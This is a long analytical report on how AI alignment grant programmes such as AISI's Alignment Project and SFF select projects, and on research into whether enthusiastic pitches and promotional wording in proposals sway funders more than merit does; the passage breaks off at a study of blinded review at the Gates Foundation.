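# Keeping persuasive pitches from outweighing research merit in AI alignment funding

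## How do alignment funders choose projects, and where can persuasion mislead them?

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the aim of alignment research as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. AISI runs a grant programme for this work, and other governments, foundations and AI companies also fund outside researchers to do it. Funders have to choose among proposals long before anyone can tell which ones helped, with little to go on beyond a written application, the applicant's past work and sometimes a conversation. A confident applicant with an ordinary idea may therefore do better than a hesitant applicant with a good one.

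*Research merit* is how much a project would advance knowledge or safety if it were funded, however well or badly the application presents it. *Persuasiveness* is how much an applicant's delivery, prose or manner raises a judge's opinion beyond what the evidence supports. An applicant's *track record* is their past work and results, not their fame or connections, though judges often encounter these together. In *peer review*, other researchers in the field score the proposals or papers. The *reliability* of their scores is how closely different judges or panels agree about the same proposal, and the *validity* is how well the scores predict what the research later achieves. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten reviewers who admire the same famous laboratory will agree about its next project, but they may all be wrong.

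An application can become more persuasive without the research improving, as a small case from 2026 shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One applicant recounts in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) that an SFF evaluator, who assesses applications and recommends grants, read the project description early and called it too abstract. The applicant rewrote the description before the deadline. This may have changed the project's chances of funding, though the project itself was presumably much the same.

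Still, the evaluator may have learned something true from the rewrite. People who understand their problem can usually say concretely what they will do about it, and vagueness sometimes means that the applicant has not worked the idea out. Clear prose and an assured manner are weak evidence, and a judge who ignored them entirely would lose information. But judges may give them more weight than they deserve.

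### Who pays

Manifund, a website where donors fund public proposals, keeps a running tally of funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The bulletin covers AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. Its compiler warns that the numbers are often best guesses from public information, so the last column of the table below gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

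| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The funder's own ceiling, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
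| SFF | $35m | $64m | Published results of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | The platform's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m (estimate) | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11m | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10m | Compiler's estimate from a multi-year pledge |
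| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder's money passes through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, a narrower category than Manifund's. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. SFF's row should be lower, because the fund also supports other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of the year's $34.33 million in AI.

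Most of this money is awarded without an open application. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic usually find grants through their own research. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work. The six funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications account for about $142 million of the expected 2026 total, or 8%. That understates how open the field is, because Coefficient Giving also runs calls for proposals, including one for founders of new safety organisations seeking anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. But for a large share of the money, the decisive step comes before anyone writes a proposal, when a programme officer decides whom to look at. Written pitches play no part in that choice, which depends heavily on reputation and acquaintance.

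### One application's path

AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is easier to follow because the institute published its rules. The first round opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards on 20 February 2026. By then, the fund had grown to £27 million.

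According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants began by submitting a short form with their name and organisation, a link to a Google Scholar, ORCID or LinkedIn profile, the team's five most relevant research outputs, and up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. After eligibility checks, the form went to one of AISI's "Research Sponsors", experts who judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (clear outputs that someone can use) and the team's capacity to deliver. An application had to pass all five criteria.

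Reputation could sway reviewers from the start. The fifth criterion is expertise and track record, which is reasonable, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warned career changers that approval is less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. But a profile page also shows an employer and a citation count, and reviewers cannot easily consider the results while ignoring the prestige. The guidance does not provide for hiding names. Persuasive writing could also sway reviewers at this stage, since 500 words leave room to claim that a method will work but little room to explain why.

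The applicants who passed then spent three to four weeks with a Research Sponsor, who helped them sharpen the plan, the budget and the "theory of change", or how the research would lead to safer AI. This help reduces the advantage of skilled writers, but it also makes the final text partly the sponsor's work, so later reviewers can infer less from its polish about the applicant's own thinking. The guidance describes no interview or live pitch, so charm and delivery are most likely to count in the meetings with the sponsor. AISI seems to have seen this danger, since it kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias".

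Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals in depth, followed by a moderation board. The reviewers had longer texts and more time, but could still see applicants' names. A board also lets judges persuade each other, so a reviewer who argues well can rescue a project that the others had marked down. AISI's *How to apply* also allowed each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, so an applicant might have to convince several audiences.

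About one application in eight passed the short-form stage, and about six in ten of those were funded. So some 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the stage where judges had the least text, and applicants rejected there got no individual feedback. AISI planned to send out first-stage results on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that timetable, judges had little time to consider more than 800 forms, which at up to 1,200 words of free text each could total nearly a million words. If good projects were rejected because of a plain style or an unknown name, it most likely happened in that week. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and try again in a later round, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

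### How much time a judge has

Two evaluators wrote about SFF's 2026 round, which gives a closer view of the workload. SFF's part-time evaluators, twelve in this round, state how much each further dollar to a project is worth, and software then divides the money. One of the two, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators were expected to commit 30 hours and that there were more than 200 applications. Thirty hours spread over 200 applications is nine minutes each, before subtracting time for any meetings.

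Evaluators don't give every application an equal nine minutes. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the other evaluator describes being told to spend one hour glancing at about 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4 for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator found this infeasible, thinks they read no application in full, and says colleagues often worked from AI summaries. SFF's staff replied under the post that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. If skimming took no time, 30 hours would allow 36 minutes for each of those 50. Both evaluators say they worked well over 30 hours, and Mowshowitz says he spent several times that in some rounds.

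An application that fails to interest any evaluator in the first twenty seconds may never get its half hour of attention. Evaluators can draw on what they already know about a familiar organisation when they skim its application, but for a stranger they have only the title and opening paragraph. I would not call this careless, because the evaluators themselves complained about it, and SFF's staff argue that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications and leave less attention for the serious ones.

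Before its main round, SFF filters applications through quick grants that one person can approve alone. About 40 "Speculators" make these grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Winning one guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, and Manifund reports SFF's statement that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The applicant whose description was too abstract likes this arrangement because an early grant shows later evaluators that someone knowledgeable has already looked at the project. But if a good pitch misled the Speculator, later evaluators see the mistaken grant as an endorsement.

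Other programmes also receive many applications. ACX Grants, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects of many kinds, received 654 in 2025 and funded 42. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that some great ideas missed out because the evaluators could not examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable. So a shortage of time both rewards slick openings and counts against projects that take long to understand, including much alignment theory.

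### Why funders learn slowly from their mistakes

Alignment funders mostly don't discover their mistakes, or not soon, which makes it hard for them to improve their judgment. Alignment Project grants last 6 to 24 months, and the value of a finished project may still be unclear, since AISI cautions that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. Informed people can disagree about whether a completed paper made anything safer. Funders also see results only from the projects they chose, so they won't know what the other 740 applicants to the Alignment Project would have found with the money.

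Early-stage funders would learn slowly even from clear results, because they expect most grants to disappoint. EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, expects most of that fund's grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one evaluator picks a great success 10% of the time and another only 5%. After 20 grants each, the better evaluator has a 12% chance of having no great successes (0.9 to the power of 20), and the worse one has a 26% chance of having two or more. Some funders take several years to make 20 grants, and the results would not settle which evaluator to trust.

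Organisations could make up for some of this by keeping good records, but turnover makes that difficult. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and that most evaluators have never done the job before.

### Aggressive pitching and the money to come

Oliver Habryka thinks the trouble starts with incentives. He helped build SFF's software and in July 2026 launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share applications and evaluators. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes, "Potential grantees are incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively, often making evaluation adversarial." An applicant gains from a grant whether or not the project has merit, knows far more about the project's weaknesses than the funder does, and decides which of them to mention. A sensible funder responds by discounting what applicants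 claim. Candid applicants then lose out, because the funder discounts their modest claims too, and they learn to exaggerate. The funder then has to spend time getting past the pitch, which leaves less time for the research question.

The incentive to mislead funders may be weaker than this suggests, because many alignment researchers want the problem solved as much as their funders do, and a reputation for overselling can last in a small field. Shared goals only help so much, though, since an applicant who sincerely overrates a project can be more convincing than one who is bluffing. Habryka also has a stake in the argument, as his platform charges donors a 3% fee for sparing them the difficulty he describes. The incentive is real, but he doesn't measure how often applicants mislead anyone, and its effect on grants still has to be established empirically.

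Distrust can also mislead funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, recorded Habryka's claim that rich donors who cannot evaluate projects and get no market feedback hand the decisions to someone they already know well. This protects them from a stranger's pitch, but personal connection is no better a guide to research merit than eloquence.

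Many more donors may soon be in this position. Mowshowitz expects a wave of giving from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, most of them very busy and expert in something other than grantmaking. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropy, for all causes. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it assumes that the wealthy give away about 10% a year, whereas in earlier waves of wealth they gave 1% or 1.5%. At those lower rates, with everything else unchanged, the range would fall to about $4 billion to $15 billion. Even the low end is twice what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and the number of people able to judge an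 alignment proposal will not grow as quickly as the money.

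## Do founders who pitch well get more money, and do they perform better?

Venture investors, like alignment funders, choose among people with large plans and little to show for them yet. But investors can see after a few years which companies grew and which closed, so startups are a good place to check whether a persuasive pitch is a sign of a good project.

*Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2025) is the most detailed study of these questions so far. It covers 1,139 videos that startups made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to Y Combinator, MassChallenge, 500 Startups, Techstars and AngelPad. These are American accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and some months of help. Each accelerator typically paid the same sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, to every startup it accepted in a given year, so the judges only had to decide whether to accept each applicant.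 They accepted founders with enthusiastic pitches more often, but the enthusiastic founders who raised money then did worse than the others.

### How software scored the pitches

The videos had a median length of 68 seconds. Hu and Ma could find them because applicants uploaded them to YouTube or Vimeo and put the link in the application form. They took ten images per second from each video and used commercial software to estimate whether the face showed happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or no particular emotion. They used other programs to estimate how excited and how pleasant the voice sounded. They also transcribed the speech with speech recognition software and counted positive and negative words, and words that convey warmth or ability.

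Hu and Ma combined the resulting ten features per pitch into one score, the "Pitch Factor", using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most across pitches, so the weights depend on which features vary together, not on a judgment of what makes a good pitch. Excitement and pleasantness in the voice are closely linked and dominate the score, with loadings of 0.91 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Happy faces have a loading of 0.08 and warm words 0.06. The score mostly measures how lively and pleasant the voice is, though Hu and Ma interpret it as overall positivity, passion and warmth.

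Hu and Ma also compared the score with human opinion. When people watched two videos and chose the more positive one, they agreed with the software about 89.5% of the time. But when 115 other people rated single videos from 1 to 9, their ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in the score, according to an earlier draft. These results are hard to reconcile. Random error in the score would normally hide a link with funding rather than create one, so the main finding may still hold. Whether the score measures what a listener would call passion is less certain.

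### Positive pitches and funding

The accelerators accepted 97 of the 1,139 startups, or 8.5%. Hu and Ma found that a pitch one standard deviation more positive than average (roughly enough to move from the middle of the group to the top sixth) was about 3 percentage points more likely to win funding, a relative increase of 35%. Among the most positive fifth of pitches, 12.3% won funding, compared with 6.1% of the least positive fifth.

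Lively founders may have had better companies, so Hu and Ma first adjusted for the content of the pitch, including how novel the idea was and whether the founder talked about cash flow, competitors or technology. This reduced the 3 points to 2.7. Adjusting for the founders' education, work history and startup experience as well reduced the figure to 2.4. To eliminate the link, the traits Hu and Ma had not measured would have to be between 2.5 and 8 times as important as the ones they had, depending on how much of the accelerators' choice perfect information could explain.

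That is reassuring if the measured traits are the main ones. But a master's degree or a senior job is a rough sign of ability, and Hu and Ma did not have the accelerators' application records, where judges may have seen evidence of merit that no database contains.

The table shows how the chance of funding changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in each individual feature, after adjusting for content.

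| Feature of the pitch | Change in chance of funding (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Overall positivity score | +2.7 |
| Happy face | +1.5 |
| Sad, angry, fearful or disgusted face | −2.9 |
| Attractive face (not part of the score) | +1.4 |
| Excited voice | +2.1 |
| Pleasant voice | +2.1 |
| Sad voice | −3.6 |
| Positive words | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| Negative words | −2.8 |
| Words conveying warmth | +2.9 |
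| Words conveying ability | −4.5 |

Looking or sounding unhappy hurt founders more than cheerfulness helped them. The last row is the oddest, because accelerators are supposed to look for able people, yet founders who talked more about ability did worse. Perhaps founders with real results to report had less need to call themselves capable.

The judges responded to substance as well as delivery. Founders who discussed cash flow were about 5 percentage points more likely to be funded, and novel ideas also did better.

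Hu and Ma computed a second score from only the moment in which a founder says the first word, about one second of video, and it also predicted funding. It added nothing once they included the score for the whole video, so the judges were probably not deciding in the first second. More likely, a founder who sounds lively at the start usually sounds lively throughout.

The sample is limited in two ways. First, MassChallenge accepted 56 of the 97 successful startups and Y Combinator 35, so the result comes almost entirely from two of the five accelerators. Second, Hu and Ma could study only videos that were still public. To check whether this skewed the result, they followed 527 recent videos, 126 of which disappeared within nine months. They found no link between disappearance and either positivity or funding. A separate sample from a university incubator, for which they had administrative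 records, gave similar results.

### How the companies did afterwards

In a large survey of venture capitalists that Hu and Ma cite, passion was among the top three factors in choosing companies. Investors are right to reward passion if it predicts success, and it might, because founders need stamina and have to win over customers and employees as well as investors.

Hu and Ma tested this on the 270 startups in their sample that had raised seed money, meaning a first investment from an accelerator or another early investor. As of August 2023, startups whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive had about 25% fewer employees. They were also 3.3 percentage points less likely to have raised venture capital (40% of all 270 had) and 3.8 points less likely to have gone public or been acquired (9% had). The earlier draft, which used a smaller group and results up to July 2019, also found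 that startups with more positive pitches performed worse.

The lively founders also raised less money from later venture capital investors, which is especially surprising because those investors presumably like enthusiasm too.

Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders and so fund weaker companies, not that enthusiasm itself damages a company. This reasoning, called an *outcome test*, comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If a bank demands better finances from one group of borrowers than from another, the borrowers it accepts from the first group should default less often. Better results among the people accepted from one group can therefore be a sign that the group faced a higher bar.

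Let *q* be a startup's true chance of success and *p* the positivity of its pitch. An unbiased investor who knows *q* funds every startup with *q* ≥ *c*, where *c* is a fixed bar. An investor swayed by delivery funds a startup when *q* + *bp* ≥ *c*, with *b* > 0. The bar for *q* is then *c* − *bp*, which falls as the pitch becomes more positive. To use invented numbers, a startup with a flat pitch might need a 10% chance of success, and one with a positive pitch only 6%. The weakest funded startup with a positive pitch would then be less likely to succeed than the weakest one with a flat pitch.

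Hu and Ma found that enthusiastic founders raised money more often but their companies did worse, as we would expect if investors held those founders to a lower standard. If enthusiasm were a sign of quality and investors weighed it correctly, these founders would still raise money more often, but their companies would normally do at least as well as the rest.

### Why this is not proof

The theory concerns startups that only just got in, but the data show averages over all those that got in, and the two can differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investors require every startup to have at least a 10% chance of success. Half the flat speakers who pass have a 10% chance and half have 30%, for an average of 20%. The lively speakers who pass all have chances between 10% and 14%, averaging 12%. The lively group does worse on average even though investors held both groups to the same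 bar. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on assumptions about how quality is spread within each group.

Another weakness is that the study's two results concern partly different investors. The funding result is about the accelerators, which accepted 97 startups. The performance result covers 270 startups, so at least 173 of them got their seed money only from other investors, who may never have watched the video. A founder who is lively on camera is probably lively in meetings too, but this is an extra assumption.

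Industry differences could also explain part of the performance gap. The performance analysis adjusts for region, accelerator, company age, pitch content and the founders' backgrounds, but not directly for industry. Lively founders might, for example, tend to start consumer apps, while quieter ones tend to start medical device companies.

Finally, early investors make most of their money from a few huge successes. Only about 24 of the 270 companies had gone public or been acquired, and a small sale counts the same as a giant one. An investor could accept worse average results for a better chance of backing a company as successful as Airbnb, and this sample is too small to show whether that strategy made investors more money.

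Across all 1,139 startups, Hu and Ma also found that those with more positive pitches did worse, after adjusting for whether each had raised seed money. This fits the theory that investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders, but it does not show whether enthusiasm is itself a sign of a weaker company. A lower bar would produce the same pattern among rejected companies, because rejected enthusiastic founders would have missed even the lower bar, while some rejected founders with flat pitches would have only just missed the higher one.

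Taken together, the evidence makes it unlikely that these investors gained much by rewarding enthusiasm. It is weaker evidence on how much they lost.

### Mistaken beliefs or a taste for enthusiasm?

Investors might hold enthusiastic founders to a lower standard because they wrongly expect such founders to succeed, or because they enjoy backing them whatever their prospects. To separate these explanations, Hu and Ma recruited 102 master's students at the Yale School of Management who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten pitches drawn at random from 62. After each pitch, they said whether they would invest, how likely the company was to survive, and how confident they were. They earned points for picking companies that did well and for accurate forecasts.

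A pitch one standard deviation more positive raised the chance that a student would invest by 10 percentage points. It also raised the student's estimate of the company's chance of survival by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 31%. But among startups that had raised money, the actual survival rate was 9.9 points lower for each standard deviation of positivity.

Hu and Ma attribute about 80% of the resulting bias to mistaken beliefs and 20% to taste. (The earlier draft has 82% and 18%.) They add the 2.3 points by which students raised their estimates to the 9.9 points by which they should have lowered them, a total error of 12.2 points. They multiply this by 1.907, a measure of how strongly the decision to invest depended on the student's estimate, which gives 23.2 points. When two students had the same estimate, a positive pitch still shifted the decision by 6.1 points. Beliefs therefore account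 for 23.2 of the 29.3 points, or 79%.

Enthusiasm's total effect on the students was 10 points, and 6.1 of those remained after adjusting for beliefs. This suggests that beliefs explain about 40% of the effect, and taste or something else explains the other 60%. Hu and Ma's share for beliefs is larger, at 80%, because they compare the students with a perfectly informed investor, who would have marked the lively founders down.

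That comparison is reasonable if the 9.9-point figure is right, but its standard error is 5.5, so the true value could be close to zero. If survival had nothing to do with positivity, the share of beliefs would be 42% under Hu and Ma's formula. The error could also be in the other direction, because people report their expectations imprecisely, which makes beliefs look less important than they are. The experiment shows that beliefs and taste both matter, but not that beliefs matter four times as much.

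A good record of how lively and quiet founders turned out could help investors who mistakenly believe that lively founders perform better. It would help less with investors who simply like enthusiastic people, since they might keep choosing them anyway.

### Women and men

Hu and Ma also found that delivery mattered more when women pitched. Among the 310 all-women teams, a one-standard-deviation increase in positivity went with a 21.8 percentage point higher chance of funding, compared with 1.6 points among the 559 all-men teams. The gap was smaller when they analysed both groups together, with 7.4 points for women and 1.6 for men. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real difference.

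Hu and Ma describe the penalty for a less positive pitch as nine times bigger for women, which matches the estimates in their earlier draft. Their newer estimates range from five to fourteen times, depending on the method. Only about 26 of the 310 women's teams got in, if accelerators accepted them at the average rate, and that is very few for an analysis with this many adjustments. Accelerators probably judged women more on their delivery, but the exact ratio is very uncertain.

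In the 270 mixed teams, only the men's delivery was linked to funding, although the women spoke for about as long. Hu and Ma suggest judges overlooked the women. They also say the statistical evidence is weak, and it was weaker in the earlier draft.

### Changing the presenter but not the pitch

Hu and Ma never altered a pitch, even in the experiment with students, so the founders in the lively videos may have differed from the others in other ways too. Experiments that use the same pitch with different presenters avoid this problem.

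Brooks, Huang and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014). In one, participants heard the same script in either a man's or a woman's voice, and 68% chose to fund the venture with the male narrator, a gap that the quality of the business could not explain. They also studied three real pitch competitions, where men did better than women. Good looks helped the men but made no difference for the women.

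In *Visuals Dominate Investor Decisions About Entrepreneurial Pitches* (2021), Chia-Jung Tsay asked people to guess how investors had responded to real pitches. Some watched silent video, while others had the sound or a transcript. Those with silent video guessed best, although they did not know what the business was. This suggests that the original investors responded strongly to what they saw. It does not show that they chose badly, since a founder's bearing could in principle reflect real competence.

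Hu and Ma's overall positivity score is mostly about the voice, but when they added a separate score for facial expression, both scores predicted funding. The overall score therefore probably understates how much faces matter, which would help reconcile it with Tsay's result.

The same pattern appears in executive hiring, where evaluators have much more time to judge. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) used detailed assessments of candidates for senior jobs. According to Hu and Ma's summary, strong interpersonal skills raised a candidate's chance of being hired by about 20%, but in companies backed by venture capital these skills were associated with worse later performance. Boards know far more about a candidate for chief executive than an accelerator learns from a one-minute video, so more information may not be enough to solve the problem. However, this is also an outcome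 test, with the same difficulty separating average from marginal candidates.

### Evidence that investors judge substance

Other studies are more favourable to investors. In *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations* (2009), Xiao-Ping Chen, Xin Yao and Suresh Kotha studied venture capitalists judging a business plan competition. They found that preparedness, meaning a well-thought-out presentation with substance, raised the chance of a favourable decision. Passion, which they defined as visible emotion such as an animated face and an energetic voice, did not.

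This result may differ from Hu and Ma's because competition judges have a business plan to examine, while a video of about a minute shows little except the founder's manner. If so, delivery matters most when judges have little else to go on. But preparedness in this study was also the judges' impression, and a well-rehearsed speaker can seem better prepared than the underlying work justifies.

For *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws worked with AngelList, a website that connects startups with investors, to randomly vary which facts appeared in emails about startups. Information about the founding team made investors more likely to click for details. Experienced investors responded only to the team, while inexperienced ones also responded to the company's progress and to the names of its existing backers.

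This shows that experienced investors pay attention to facts about people, without seeing or hearing them, and do not simply follow other investors. But investors who click may not go on to invest. Facts about a team also include famous universities and employers, so investors may be responding partly to prestige. Hu and Ma cite Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, who argue that, at the margin, investors should give more weight to the business itself.

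*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) provides the best evidence that experts can recognise a good project on paper. It followed more than 500 ventures in a mentoring programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Experienced mentors read short summaries and said which ventures interested them, without meeting the founders. Ventures that drew more interest were more likely to reach the market, but only in fields that depend on research and development, such as medical devices and energy. For software and consumer internet companies, the mentors' interest predicted little.

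So even without a pitch, the mentors had some success in technical fields. This is plausibly because an expert can check a claim about a battery against known science, whereas an app's success depends on whether users will like it.

### What carries over to research grants

Alignment funders rarely ask for a pitch video, and the five-accelerator study provides little evidence about written applications. Delivery can still matter when funder and applicant talk, such as in a call with a programme officer or in the Alignment Project's meetings with sponsors. Hu and Ma cite psychological research in which watching a recorded interview and conducting one in person led to similar biases, so a live format alone is unlikely to prevent them. The size of the effect may be quite different, however, since a half-hour call leaves time for questions about the work.

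Liveliness should also be a poorer guide to research merit than to business success. Founders spend much of their time persuading people, and a founder who cannot persuade may fail even with a good product. If a lively pitch did not predict success even for founders, there is little reason to expect it to predict who will find a flaw in a training method. The argument is weaker for grants to start an organisation or run a training programme, because those grantees will have to recruit staff and raise money.

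The mentors' partial success suggests that reviewers may be able to judge technical proposals if they know enough to check the claims. But the mentors were predicting whether a product would reach the market, and alignment research has no equivalent event.

For the same reason, alignment funders cannot simply copy the outcome test. They would need a substitute for the market, such as having experts who never met the grantees grade the finished work some years later. They would also need many grants, since Hu and Ma got uncertain answers even with 270 funded companies. The Alignment Project made 60 awards in its first round.

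Unlike outside researchers, funders can record their own scores for each applicant before and after a call. They can then compare the graded results of projects that passed only because of the call with those of projects that would have passed without it. If the first group does clearly worse than projects in the second that passed by an equally narrow margin, the calls are probably lowering the bar. This method compares projects near the bar directly, whereas the accelerator study had to rely on averages.

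## How does the wording of a written proposal affect its chances?

Most applications for research money are written, so reviewers don't see the applicant's face or hear a lively voice, but applicants can still oversell their work through their choice of words. Calling an experiment "groundbreaking" takes no extra work and doesn't help the reviewer understand how it will be done.

Researchers who study this count *promotional words*, which a writer could delete or replace with neutral ones without changing the information in the sentence. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that 130 promotional adjectives became more common between 1985 and 2020. One later paper reports that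 promotional words more than doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million, but another reports a rise of over 1,300%. The larger figure is probably an average over individual words, some of which were very rare in 1985.

### Promotional words and funding

To tell whether promotional words help a proposal, we need to compare funded applications with rejected ones, which might contain just as many. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, obtained the full text of both. Their largest set was 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, which accepted 16.8% of them. They also had 2,649 applications to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), all from one leading American university. The 139 promotional words on their list made up about 1% of the text in a typical proposal, or one word every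 four sentences.

Peng and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of promotional words in a Novo Nordisk proposal was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. They adjusted for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender, and for the proposal's length, readability, budget, programme and year. Results were similar for NIH and NSF proposals. The table shows their models' predictions for Novo Nordisk proposals. The 20% in the first row is calculated from the odds, and the last two rows cover only funded projects.

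| Outcome | 1% promotional words | 2% promotional words |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | 14.8% | About 20% |
| Novelty score of the proposal | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Average impact factor of the journals that published the results | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Highest impact factor among those journals | 12.0 | 16.0 |

However, few applicants differ by a whole percentage point in their share of promotional words. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied medical proposals to Novo Nordisk and NIH and found a standard deviation of 0.4 points, or about eleven extra promotional words in a typical Novo Nordisk proposal of 2,800 words. By their estimates, eleven more such words would be associated with a rise in the chance of funding from 17.4% to just under 20%, a relative increase of about 13%. The comparable increase for livelier pitches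 at the accelerators Hu and Ma studied was 35%.

Without adjustments, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded Novo Nordisk proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of only about one word per proposal. The applicants' past performance and earlier grants explained much more of the funding decisions. The two studies share several authors and apparently much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

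### Do strong words mislead reviewers or describe stronger ideas?

Strong wording might persuade reviewers regardless of an idea's quality, or applicants with better ideas might describe them more strongly because they have more to be excited about. Peng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because proposals with more promotional words were also more novel and led to papers in more prominent journals.

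The outcome test from the startup research seems at first to support them, since the strongly worded projects that won funding did better than the others, whereas the lively founders' companies did worse.

But promotional writing may also improve the measure of success. A journal's impact factor is roughly the number of citations its average paper receives, and the editors and reviewers who decide what a prominent journal publishes may also like strong wording. Applicants who write this way in proposals probably do so in papers too. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the 139 words also became more common in journal abstracts from NIH-funded research. Citations have the same weakness, because *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that papers with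 promotional abstracts are cited more. So the strongly worded projects may have produced better research, or the researchers may have kept persuading people with strong wording.

The novelty result is less open to this objection, because Peng and colleagues computed novelty from each proposal's bibliography. For every pair of journals a proposal cited, they compared how often earlier papers had cited both with how often chance would predict. Proposals with many unusual pairs got high novelty scores. Promotional wording was correlated with novelty, but novelty didn't raise the chance of funding at Novo Nordisk. Applicants with unusual ideas may therefore use more promotional wording, but this doesn't explain why proposals with more of it were more likely to be funded.

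Peng and colleagues also used software to rate how positive proposals sounded. When they replaced all the promotional words with neutral synonyms, the rating fell for about nine in ten NIH and NSF proposals. A drop was almost inevitable, since the replaced words had been chosen for being promotional, and no reviewer read the altered proposals. Separately, the rating did not predict funding once they accounted for the share of promotional words. If those words worked by making a proposal sound more positive, the rating should still have helped predict funding, although it may be too crude to measure what reviewers notice.

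Applicants' characteristics also affect how they write. Qiu and colleagues found that the youngest applicants used nearly 50% more promotional words than the oldest, and that those requesting the most money used more than those requesting the least. Young researchers may have bolder ideas, but they also have shorter records and more need to sell themselves.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Sending reviewers the same proposals with and without the promotional words would be a much better test, and Qiu and colleagues call for such experiments. Until then, alignment funders can reasonably ignore the promotional words, since even the adjusted link with funding is modest. They should not automate this with the existing list, because it includes "robust", "scalable" and "safer", which are promotional in a medical proposal but often have technical meanings in alignment research.

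### Broad and narrow words at the Gates Foundation

*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (2019), by Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray, provides the best evidence that reviewers can favour a style without getting better research. The study covers 6,794 short proposals that US-based researchers sent to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers were not told who the applicants were. Women still received lower scores than men, and the proposals' topics, the reviewers' characteristics and the applicants' earlier records did not explain the gap.

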